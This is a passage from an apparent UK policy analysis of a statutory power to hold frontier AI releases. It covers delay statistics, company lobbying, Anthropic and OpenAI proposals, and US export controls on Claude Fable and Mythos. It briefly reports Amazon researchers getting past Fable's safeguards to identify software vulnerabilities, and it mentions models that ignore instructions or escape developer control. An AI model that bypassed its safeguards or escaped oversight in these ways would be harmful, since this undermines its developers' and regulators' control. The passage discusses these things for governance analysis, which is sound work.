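Burnham's breakup of the department may explain why the work on compulsory testing lapsed, because an unfinished policy depends on a minister who wants it and officials who keep working on it. A new prime minister also has no particular reason to finish his predecessor's projects. But Narayan worked on AI under both prime ministers, and Burnham gave him a seat at the Cabinet table, so he could have revived the plan quickly if Burnham had wanted it. By December Reynolds was rejecting compulsory testing outright, so the government now defends not requiring tests, whatever caused the work to lapse.

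Lack of parliamentary time is not a convincing excuse either. Ministers moved fast when they wanted new powers over chatbots. That was easier because voters could see the harm, a suitable bill was already in Parliament, and few people wanted to defend the companies. Frontier AI is technically harder to legislate for, and a law would mostly prevent disasters, so its benefits would be harder to see. Even so, ministers could have written a bill in two years if they had badly wanted one.

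A better explanation is that both governments have taken the risks seriously but preferred to reduce them in ways that avoid conflict with AI companies or Washington. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supports this reading. The committee of MPs and peers found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, but had also taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. AISI's budget and the work on cyber defence are real commitments, but unlike a binding rule on launches, neither requires developers to do anything they do not want to do.

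In 2025, officials and Labour insiders gave the American explanation for the delay in private, while ministers kept promising a bill. Reynolds now says openly that dependence on foreign models is a reason not to legislate. This makes the government's position easier to challenge, because MPs can ask him for evidence that Britain would lose access to those models if it passed a testing law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report listed ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and the lack of a power to stop them. Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so MPs should get a written answer by mid-January 2027.

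## Would AI companies keep models or investment out of Britain?

If ministers could hold releases, AI companies would probably keep some products out of Britain for a while, as they already have over data protection law. They are much less likely to leave, since several are expanding their London offices and a short hold would cost them far less than giving up their British customers. Their plans for British data centres are less certain, but mainly because of the price and supply of electricity.

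### How often have companies held models back?

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the most thorough count so far of delayed and withheld releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies withheld 7% of these releases from the UK or made them available there later than in the United States. For the EU, the figure was 11%.

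That is about 26 releases in Britain over eight years and about 41 in the EU. Together they roughly match the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. The other 349 or so releases reached Britain without a delay.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. If regulation explains the same share of the British cases, it held back about 21 releases, or fewer than three a year. The number may be lower, since GovAI found that regulatory barriers were greater in the EU.

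These attributions are tentative because they are based on public sources, and often the main public evidence about a delay is the company's own explanation. A company that is short of chips or behind schedule may prefer to blame a regulator. The percentages are also a poor measure of how much British users lost, because a minor update counts the same as a flagship model, and a delay of a few weeks counts the same as a permanent absence.

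The best models have nearly always reached Britain and the EU without delay. GovAI tracked which model ranked highest over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and found that Britain never had to wait for the leading model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could still build the model into their own software from the day of the American launch.

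Delays have also become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Britain or the EU. GovAI suggests that this is because regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models, and because the developers have turned from research groups into businesses with compliance staff and a reason to sell widely. Meta fits the second explanation. It held back about 15% of its releases in Britain and 26% in the EU, more than any other company in the study, and it probably loses less when a model launches late because it earns most of its money from advertising.

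In October, Smith argued against the new powers in the cyber bill, citing the study's 7% figure as evidence that "regulatory friction" was delaying British access to frontier models. She is right that it has delayed some. But she worries more about losing quick access to the most capable models, which British firms need for cyber defence, and GovAI found no British delay for those models. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, drew a milder conclusion in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, saying that policymakers should consider delays to model access as one factor when they design and apply rules.

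### Would a hold have the same effect as data protection law?

Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays in the study, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text products. A release hold would work differently in several ways, some of which make the study look too reassuring.

The most important difference from data protection law is that a hold would target the most capable models. Data protection law does not become stricter as a model gets better at hacking, which helps explain why the top-ranked model always reached Britain on time. A hold would apply when testers found a dangerous capability, and the newest flagship is the most likely to have one. The past eight years are therefore weak evidence that Britain would keep getting the best model on launch day if ministers had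 this power.

The cause of the delay would differ too. Under data protection law, a company usually decides whether to risk a launch, and it may hold back because it can't predict what the regulator will do. Under a hold, the government would decide and, in a well-drafted law, give reasons and an end date. A company can plan around that more easily than around an open-ended legal risk. It may also be able to fix a weak safeguard within weeks, whereas removing personal data from a finished model is very difficult.

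Britain would also be acting alone, so a company that changed a model only to satisfy British ministers would gain access only to the British market. By contrast, the UK and EU have similar data protection laws, so a company that adapts a product to one needs few further changes for the other, and can reach more than 500 million people across both.

Britain and the EU had broadly the same law on paper. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays, 11% against 7%, because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Companies apparently reacted to how predictable the regulator was as well as to what the law said. If so, a hold with published tests and a short deadline would keep fewer products out of Britain than a vague power to intervene.

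The EU's AI Act is a closer comparison, because it places safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release. However, those duties began only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the study ended, and the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*. The European Commission can now tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. If the big developers keep launching in the EU under that power, they will find it harder to argue that a similar British power is intolerable. They could still say that the EU's much larger market justifies the trouble.

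Companies and commentators were blaming the AI Act before it had much effect. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed European delays that people had attributed to the Digital Markets Act (Apple), data protection law (Meta) and the AI Act (OpenAI). The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models were still nine months away. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed European and British regulation for the absence of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had launched elsewhere in December 2024. OpenAI released it in Europe and Britain in late February, less than three months after its American launch.

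### What could a company do about a hold?

A developer facing a hold would have four main choices. It could postpone the launch everywhere until British ministers were satisfied, launch elsewhere first, change the model, or leave the British market.

| Choice | Revenue | Precedent | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone everywhere | Delays sales of the new model worldwide | Lets a mid-sized country set the global timetable | Looks responsible, though rivals may get ahead |
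| Launch elsewhere first | Delays sales of the new model in Britain only | Accepts the hold, but limits it to one country | Has to explain why a product on sale abroad worries British testers |
| Change the model | Costs engineering time, and some sales if stricter safeguards block legitimate work | Gives a government some say over design | Can present the model as fixed |
| Leave Britain | Gives up all British sales | Warns other governments against similar laws | Looks unreliable to business customers everywhere |

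Launching elsewhere first would usually be the cheapest option. Suppose a company earns 5% of its revenue in Britain and a hold lasts four weeks. Even if the hold stopped all its British sales, the company would lose less than 0.4% of a year's revenue. The actual loss would be smaller because customers would keep paying for its older models. Leaving Britain for a year would cost the full 5%, at least 13 times as much.

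This calculation leaves out competition, which probably worries companies more. If ministers held an OpenAI model while Google launched a similar one, some British customers would switch, and OpenAI could lose multi-year contracts over a delay of a few weeks. Developers would therefore care a lot about whether ministers applied the same tests to everyone. If they did, a company might welcome a hold on a careless rival.

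A company might also fight a hold that does it little harm because of the precedent. If Britain can delay a launch, Canada, Japan and India may want the same power, and a developer could end up negotiating with a dozen governments over every model. It would then have a reason to make the first such law look like a mistake, by keeping a model out of Britain for longer than the law required or by publicly blaming ministers. But other governments could learn from a hold that went smoothly, and a few might rely on British test results instead of running their own tests.

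Changing the model would be a suitable response if the danger came from weak safeguards. Developers already sell the same underlying technology with different levels of safeguards, and could give British users a stricter version until they had fixed the problem. A fault in the model's underlying behaviour, such as a tendency to ignore instructions when working alone for long periods, would be harder to address. Fixing it might take more training, and by then the company could be close to launching its next model.

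Italy has tried something close to a hold. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made these changes to return to a market smaller than Britain's. The order concerned privacy, though, and the changes were easy to make. A dispute over whether a model could help someone build a weapon might take longer to settle.

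A company that expected trouble might leave Britain out of the first wave of a launch as a routine precaution, before any hold and without announcing it. This would be the hardest response for ministers to see.

### What happened to Stargate UK?

Ministers also worry about investment, and the best-known setback is Stargate UK. OpenAI announced the project with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British startup Nscale in September 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), it would have started with about 8,000 Nvidia processors and could have grown to 31,000, at sites including Cobalt Park near Newcastle and Blyth in Northumberland. OpenAI's models could have run in Britain for public services, banks and national security work. The state visit generated £150 billion of inward investment in total, according to a Reuters figure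 that TechRound repeats.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. It said it was still exploring the idea, but would go ahead only once British regulation and energy costs could support a long-term investment. The government called the decision disappointing.

The energy problem was real. The Next Web put British industrial electricity prices at more than four times those in the United States. Developers had also requested far more grid connections than the network could supply, and their requests rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. A data centre takes up to two years to build, but a grid connection takes three to eight. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that the power shortage that has delayed Nscale's supercomputer may last until the 2030s.

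OpenAI's regulatory concern was mainly copyright, as Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also reported. Ministers had wanted to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but most respondents to their consultation rejected the idea, and the government put off a decision. It is unclear how much this mattered to a project designed to run models, though The Next Web suggests that owning infrastructure in Britain might have exposed OpenAI to British copyright claims. None of these accounts mentions safety testing or a power to stop releases.

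OpenAI had its own reasons to save money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) linked the pause to a wider effort to limit spending before going public. The project may also have been at an early stage. According to Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026), the Guardian reported in July that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard and no sign of construction where a supercomputer was supposed to go.

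Stargate UK shows how investment can work as leverage. OpenAI never said how much it would spend, so it could easily suspend the project and name a change in British policy among its conditions for returning. Another company could do the same over a release hold. But ministers should discount such a threat when the company has not yet bought land or secured power, because the project might fail anyway. They can also bargain with priority access to the grid, since the government decides which data centres get it.

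### Would the London offices close?

The companies' offices are a firmer commitment. Quartz (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it kept its plans to expand in London, which it describes as its largest international research hub. Anthropic has more than 200 staff in London and is moving to an office there with room for 800, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*.

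Companies open research offices where they can find researchers. London is near several leading universities and has a large pool of people who have worked at DeepMind, many of whom would rather change employer than move to San Francisco. A delay to one product in Britain would not change that. An office also does not depend on local sales, so a company could keep its scientists in London while withholding a model from British customers.

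A hold would more likely hurt Britain in companies' later decisions. A company choosing between London, Paris and Zurich for its next 200 jobs might count the hold against Britain, and nobody outside the company would know. City AM reports that British officials had tried to attract Anthropic after its relations with the US government worsened. Officials who have spent months trying to attract a company are unlikely to want a public fight with it over a launch date.

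### How do the companies lobby ministers?

Public records show more about who has access to ministers than about what they discuss. Britain's register of lobbyists covers consultants who work for clients but not companies' own staff. Departments publish lists of ministers' outside meetings, usually with only a few words about the subject. If a company privately told a minister that it would withhold a model, the public would probably find out only through a leak.

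AI companies have hired people who know how government works. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for two years after leaving office. Two months later OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former chancellor, to lead its work with national governments. Neither appointment proves that anyone lobbied against a testing law, but they do mean that the companies would know whom to contact in government if they objected to a hold.

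OpenAI's statement on Stargate UK was also a form of lobbying, since the company was publicly telling ministers that regulation was one of the obstacles to a data centre. The best evidence of what a company asks for in private comes from Washington, where someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress.

### What do the companies say about binding rules?

Anthropic's public position comes closest to supporting a release hold. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the details, proposing rules for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to bring in an independent evaluator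 and test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Under the framework, a government agency could then act if a developer skipped the required tests, used an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

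Anthropic pairs these powers with possible limits. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with a faster route if catastrophe was imminent. It might also be allowed to act only on violations set out in law, not on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government but invites other countries to adapt it, so it could not easily object to Britain simply having such a power.

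The bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026 was much narrower. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

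The procedure would also have favoured the developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could also have certified themselves.

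Suppose AISI found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under the June options, an independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe could be enough for the agency to seek a remedy. Under the October draft, officials would have to persuade a judge that the harm was imminent, even though nobody had yet tried to use the model that way. They probably couldn't do that in the few days before a launch.

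TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the backlash. The company's head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

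Hashim thinks Anthropic was putting its business interests first and also protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it. The second motive matters for Britain because a company that fears arbitrary orders will object more to ministers having wide discretion than to a power with published grounds and a quick appeal to a judge. British drafters could include both safeguards without adopting the draft's very high threshold.

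OpenAI supports compulsory testing but has not endorsed a power to block releases. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. According to a passage quoted on longform.social, the blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before public release. But CAISI could not stop a release, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* treats this as the sharpest difference from Anthropic's framework.

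OpenAI's position has shifted. In 2023 it advocated licensing for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and licensing is stricter than a hold. In a more recent statement on AI policy, OpenAI says that governments should set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Enforcing those bars would require authority that a regulator limited to evaluation does not have.

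The other large developers have shown their views most clearly in Europe. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Google signed it but warned that the Act could slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty. This suggests that Meta would be the most likely large developer to hold products back from Britain, which fits its record in the GovAI study.

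At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which Britain co-hosted, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they themselves would set in advance. Nobody can enforce the promise, but a minister who delayed the release of a model that had crossed its developer's threshold could fairly claim to be asking only for what the company had already agreed to do.

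These positions weaken Reynolds's argument that Britain could lose access to models if it made testing a legal duty, because the two leading American developers have both asked their own government for such a duty. But they would prefer one set of American rules to separate rules in every country, so they might not support a British law.

### Which releases have companies delayed themselves?

Companies sometimes decide that a model is too dangerous to sell freely. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI found that it completed expert-level cyber tasks more than 70% of the time. Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public, and instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems first. The members included Amazon, Apple and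 Nvidia, and later the EU's cyber security agency, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, for general use. A US government order then took both models offline for a time. OpenAI has also used trusted-access releases for GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. None of these decisions counts as a British delay in GovAI's figures, because the figures compare Britain with the United States and the general public in both countries had to wait.

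The Mythos case weakens the claim that a delay of several weeks would be commercially unbearable. Anthropic restricted what was probably its most valuable product for about two months, and many businesses became keener to talk to it. City AM reports that British bank bosses contacted the company more often because they were worried about its new models. The Mythos release also resembles what a sensible hold might require, with defenders getting the model first, the developer then strengthening the safeguards, and the public launch coming last.

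But a company gives up less when it makes the decision itself. Anthropic chose the date, applied the restriction worldwide and got credit for caution. A British order would take away the company's control of the timing, and the publicity would be about what officials had found. Anthropic has also called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, but for the whole industry. A developer willing to slow down alongside its rivals may still resent being the only one that has to.

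Voluntary delays also show that Britain can lose access to a model without passing any law. When a developer limits a powerful model to a few dozen organisations, it decides which British hospitals, banks or agencies can use it. A statutory power might improve Britain's position if ministers could agree to an early release to trusted organisations in return for a later public launch.

### Would a company really leave?

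Technology companies have threatened to leave before. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since expanded there. He made the threat while European politicians were still negotiating the text, when threats are most useful and least risky for the company making them.

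Companies are more willing to withdraw part of a service than all of it. In February 2025, after the government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data, the company stopped offering its strongest cloud storage encryption to new British users but kept selling iPhones in Britain. Apple also had a reason of principle to resist, because complying could have weakened security for its customers around the world. A release hold would rarely give a developer such a reason, because obeying it in Britain would leave the product unchanged everywhere else.

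Ministers should therefore take some threats more seriously than others. A warning that a particular model will arrive late is believable, because a hold is meant to delay release. Meta could also plausibly withhold a free product from Britain, or a developer postpone a data centre it already had doubts about. But a threat by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to stop serving British customers over a hold of a few weeks would probably be a bluff, because any one that left would lose its British business to the other two. Britain would suffer lasting harm only if all three left together.

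The terms of the law could change this. If a hold had no time limit, or ministers could impose one without evidence, a company could not promise its British clients that they would ever get the next model. Banks and software firms might then move the affected work to offices abroad, leaving the developer with a smaller British market and less reason to stay. A demand for the model's weights would be a stronger reason to leave, because a single leak could destroy the advantage the company had spent billions of dollars to gain.

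Even a company that strongly objected to a hold would have less drastic options than leaving. It could challenge the order in court, brief the newspapers about the benefits British patients and startups were missing, or ask the White House to complain on its behalf.

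## What pressure could the United States apply?

The United States could press Britain through trade, technology partnerships and access to American models. It has used each of these since 2025, in disputes about taxes, online safety and cyber security. No American official appears to have publicly opposed a British release hold, though British ministers have not proposed one. The most useful evidence comes from 2026, when Britain twice lost access to frontier models because of decisions in Washington, even though Britain had no frontier AI law.

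### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It covers nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. On AI, the two governments planned to do joint research, share technical standards and align their policies more closely, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*.

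The deal is an informal memorandum of understanding, so neither government can enforce it. It also made the start of cooperation depend on progress with a wider trade deal that the two countries had announced in May 2025. American negotiators unhappy about food standards or taxes could therefore hold up work on AI.

Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. These were the companies' own pledges, and progress on them has not closely matched progress in talks between the two governments. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, about two months after those talks had reportedly resumed.

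Washington had reportedly halted those talks in December 2025. Downing Street insisted it was still in "active conversations" with the Americans, according to MoneyAM's *No 10 insists talks with US on tech deal ongoing* (2025). Kirkwood attributes the breakdown to continued trade disagreements, particularly over British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes; AI safety was not among the main complaints.

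In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that talks had restarted but were still stuck on the digital services tax and online safety. In June, Key (2026) described the deal as "still on ice" in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, and in late October Kirkwood saw only a partial revival. Britain therefore has less to lose from a suspension than it did in 2025, which makes the threat weaker. But ministers still want to complete the deal, and a British rule that delayed American products would give Washington another reason to wait.

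In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then Starmer's business secretary, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a similar partnership (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). Such a partnership might make Britain a little less dependent on American goodwill, but it could not replace the American models.

Military cooperation has gone better. In September 2026 the two countries announced a partnership between the Ministry of Defence's AI taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office. According to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), they will develop systems that work together at sea and in the air, and help protect critical infrastructure. The announcement came in the same week as reports that the White House was keeping new models from AISI, so the United States can restrict one kind of AI cooperation while expanding another. It would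 probably be reluctant to cut military work over a release hold, because its forces benefit from allies with compatible equipment.

### Digital taxes and online safety

Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide, including more than £25 million from British users. A search company that earned £1 billion from British users would owe about £20 million.

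The tax took effect in 2020. Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over it, arguing that it discriminated against firms such as Google and Amazon. In February 2025 his second administration warned that it would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that discriminated against American companies, and answer them with tariffs. Kirkwood writes that Keir Starmer's government nearly cut the tax in return for lower tariffs, but eventually kept it.

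The pressure increased again after Andy Burnham took office. In August 2026 the Trump administration said its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff", and British ministers signalled that they were willing to reconsider the digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). But Politico reported that they would replace the tax with "a global solution" only once one existed, and governments have been trying to agree on one for years. The tax was still in force when Kirkwood wrote in late October.

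Kirkwood thinks online safety may be even more contentious than the tax. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. American critics say rules like these restrict free speech. Britain has kept the Act, and in 2026, during the dispute with Washington, Parliament gave ministers powers to bring chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

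British concessions have so far been mostly verbal. Before taking office, Burnham had suggested he would enforce technology rules more firmly and abandon his predecessor's "tech boosterism". PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials, days before Burnham became prime minister, that he would not target American technology firms. A release hold would make that assurance hard to defend, because most of the models it delayed would be American.

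The digital services tax raises the same problem. Its thresholds mostly catch large American firms, although it does not mention nationality. A hold that applied only to the most capable models would also fall mostly on American firms, and Washington could call it discriminatory however carefully Parliament drafted it. Ministers would have a better answer if they applied the same tests to Chinese models, at least those that Chinese companies sell through their own servers.

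A tariff would hit British exporters such as carmakers and whisky distillers, which have nothing to do with frontier AI and would press ministers to give way. It would be an extreme response to a four-week delay that cost an American developer less than 0.4% of its annual revenue, but Trump has threatened tariffs over the UK's digital services tax, which also takes a small sum from Google, at 2% of its British revenue.

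The tax has survived six years of threats, which suggests that a British government can keep a measure Washington dislikes. Introducing a new one may be harder. Ministers can keep the tax by doing nothing, but a hold would need a bill, and American officials would have months to object while Parliament debated it. The chatbot powers show that ministers can still legislate under this kind of pressure when they have strong public support.

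### How Britain lost Claude Fable in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations doing defensive cyber security work. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water. AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

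Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic gives a different account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

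On the evening of 12 June, Washington time, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Key reports that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Because it could not check every user's nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

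Both grounds were open to challenge. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, Mayer Brown says, and it had concluded in three advisory opinions that using software remotely did not count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it odd to cite a rule about particular countries in an order covering nearly all foreigners. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. These arguments were little help to British users in the meantime, because Anthropic had already complied.

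Those users had Fable for only three days before they lost it, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Key called the disruption minimal. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly found their tools disabled, which is probably true of some of them. The same order six months after launch would have done far more damage.

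Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for a British exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. The order had little to do with Britain. American officials reportedly first wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models completely, and they indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

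G7 leaders meeting in France that week discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (Michael West Media, *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*, 2026). Narayan said the ban showed why Britain needed more of its own AI capability. The government already had a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but leading developers spend many times that on their models every year, so the fund cannot end Britain's dependence on them.

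On 26 June a second letter let some trusted partners, all of them American, use Mythos 5 again, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

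SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes Fable's return to a system for checking users' nationality. That is probably wrong, because Anthropic's detailed account mentions no such system, and none was needed once the controls ended.

Anthropic also promised American agencies more early access to its most important models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. The announcement contained no similar promises to Britain. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the US government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

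Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 1 July. AISI had the model by its cyber test in late July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the testers used a version without Fable's cyber safeguards. Within about six weeks of the order, British scientists had regained the kind of access that makes their tests most useful.

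### How AISI lost early access in September

After June, the White House relied more on informal requests. OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. In September the administration turned to British testers.

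By 9 September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to expand access.

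On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

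Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, American officials will want to fix their own systems before anyone else sees the model. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so the delay could leave them exposed for longer.

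A senior American official gave Politico a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies." The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which says that AISI and the US government both tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If there was such a policy, it was probably only a few months old.

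The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5.1, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. For the three models launched on 22 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relies on Politico's sources. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment to other outlets, and it is unclear whether Google received the same request.

Burnham's government responded with private diplomacy instead of a public dispute. Narayan lobbied for access, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary of the report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher mentions no British concession in return.

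Narayan confirmed the news to Parliament the next day but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which leaves some doubt about how soon OpenAI and Anthropic started sharing models again. The Straits Times reported that the companies and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 more than two weeks before the first report, so the disruption lasted at least a month. The White House restricted AISI's access with a request and restored it by dropping the request. Britain gained no lasting right to see new models, so its access could be interrupted again.

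### Would avoiding regulation protect Britain's access?

Both episodes give ministers a reason to be cautious. A tariff hurts American importers, but asking a company not to share a model with AISI does little harm to the United States. Such a request is also quick and needs no vote in Congress. A developer that depends on the US government for contracts and export licences will usually do what Washington asks, even if it values AISI's advice highly. If Trump wanted to retaliate against a British hold, repeating the September request would probably be his easiest option.

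That request could also make a hold much less useful. To justify delaying a model, ministers would need evidence that it was dangerous, and most of that evidence would come from AISI. If AISI first saw a model on launch day, ministers would have to either stop the release without test results or let it go ahead.

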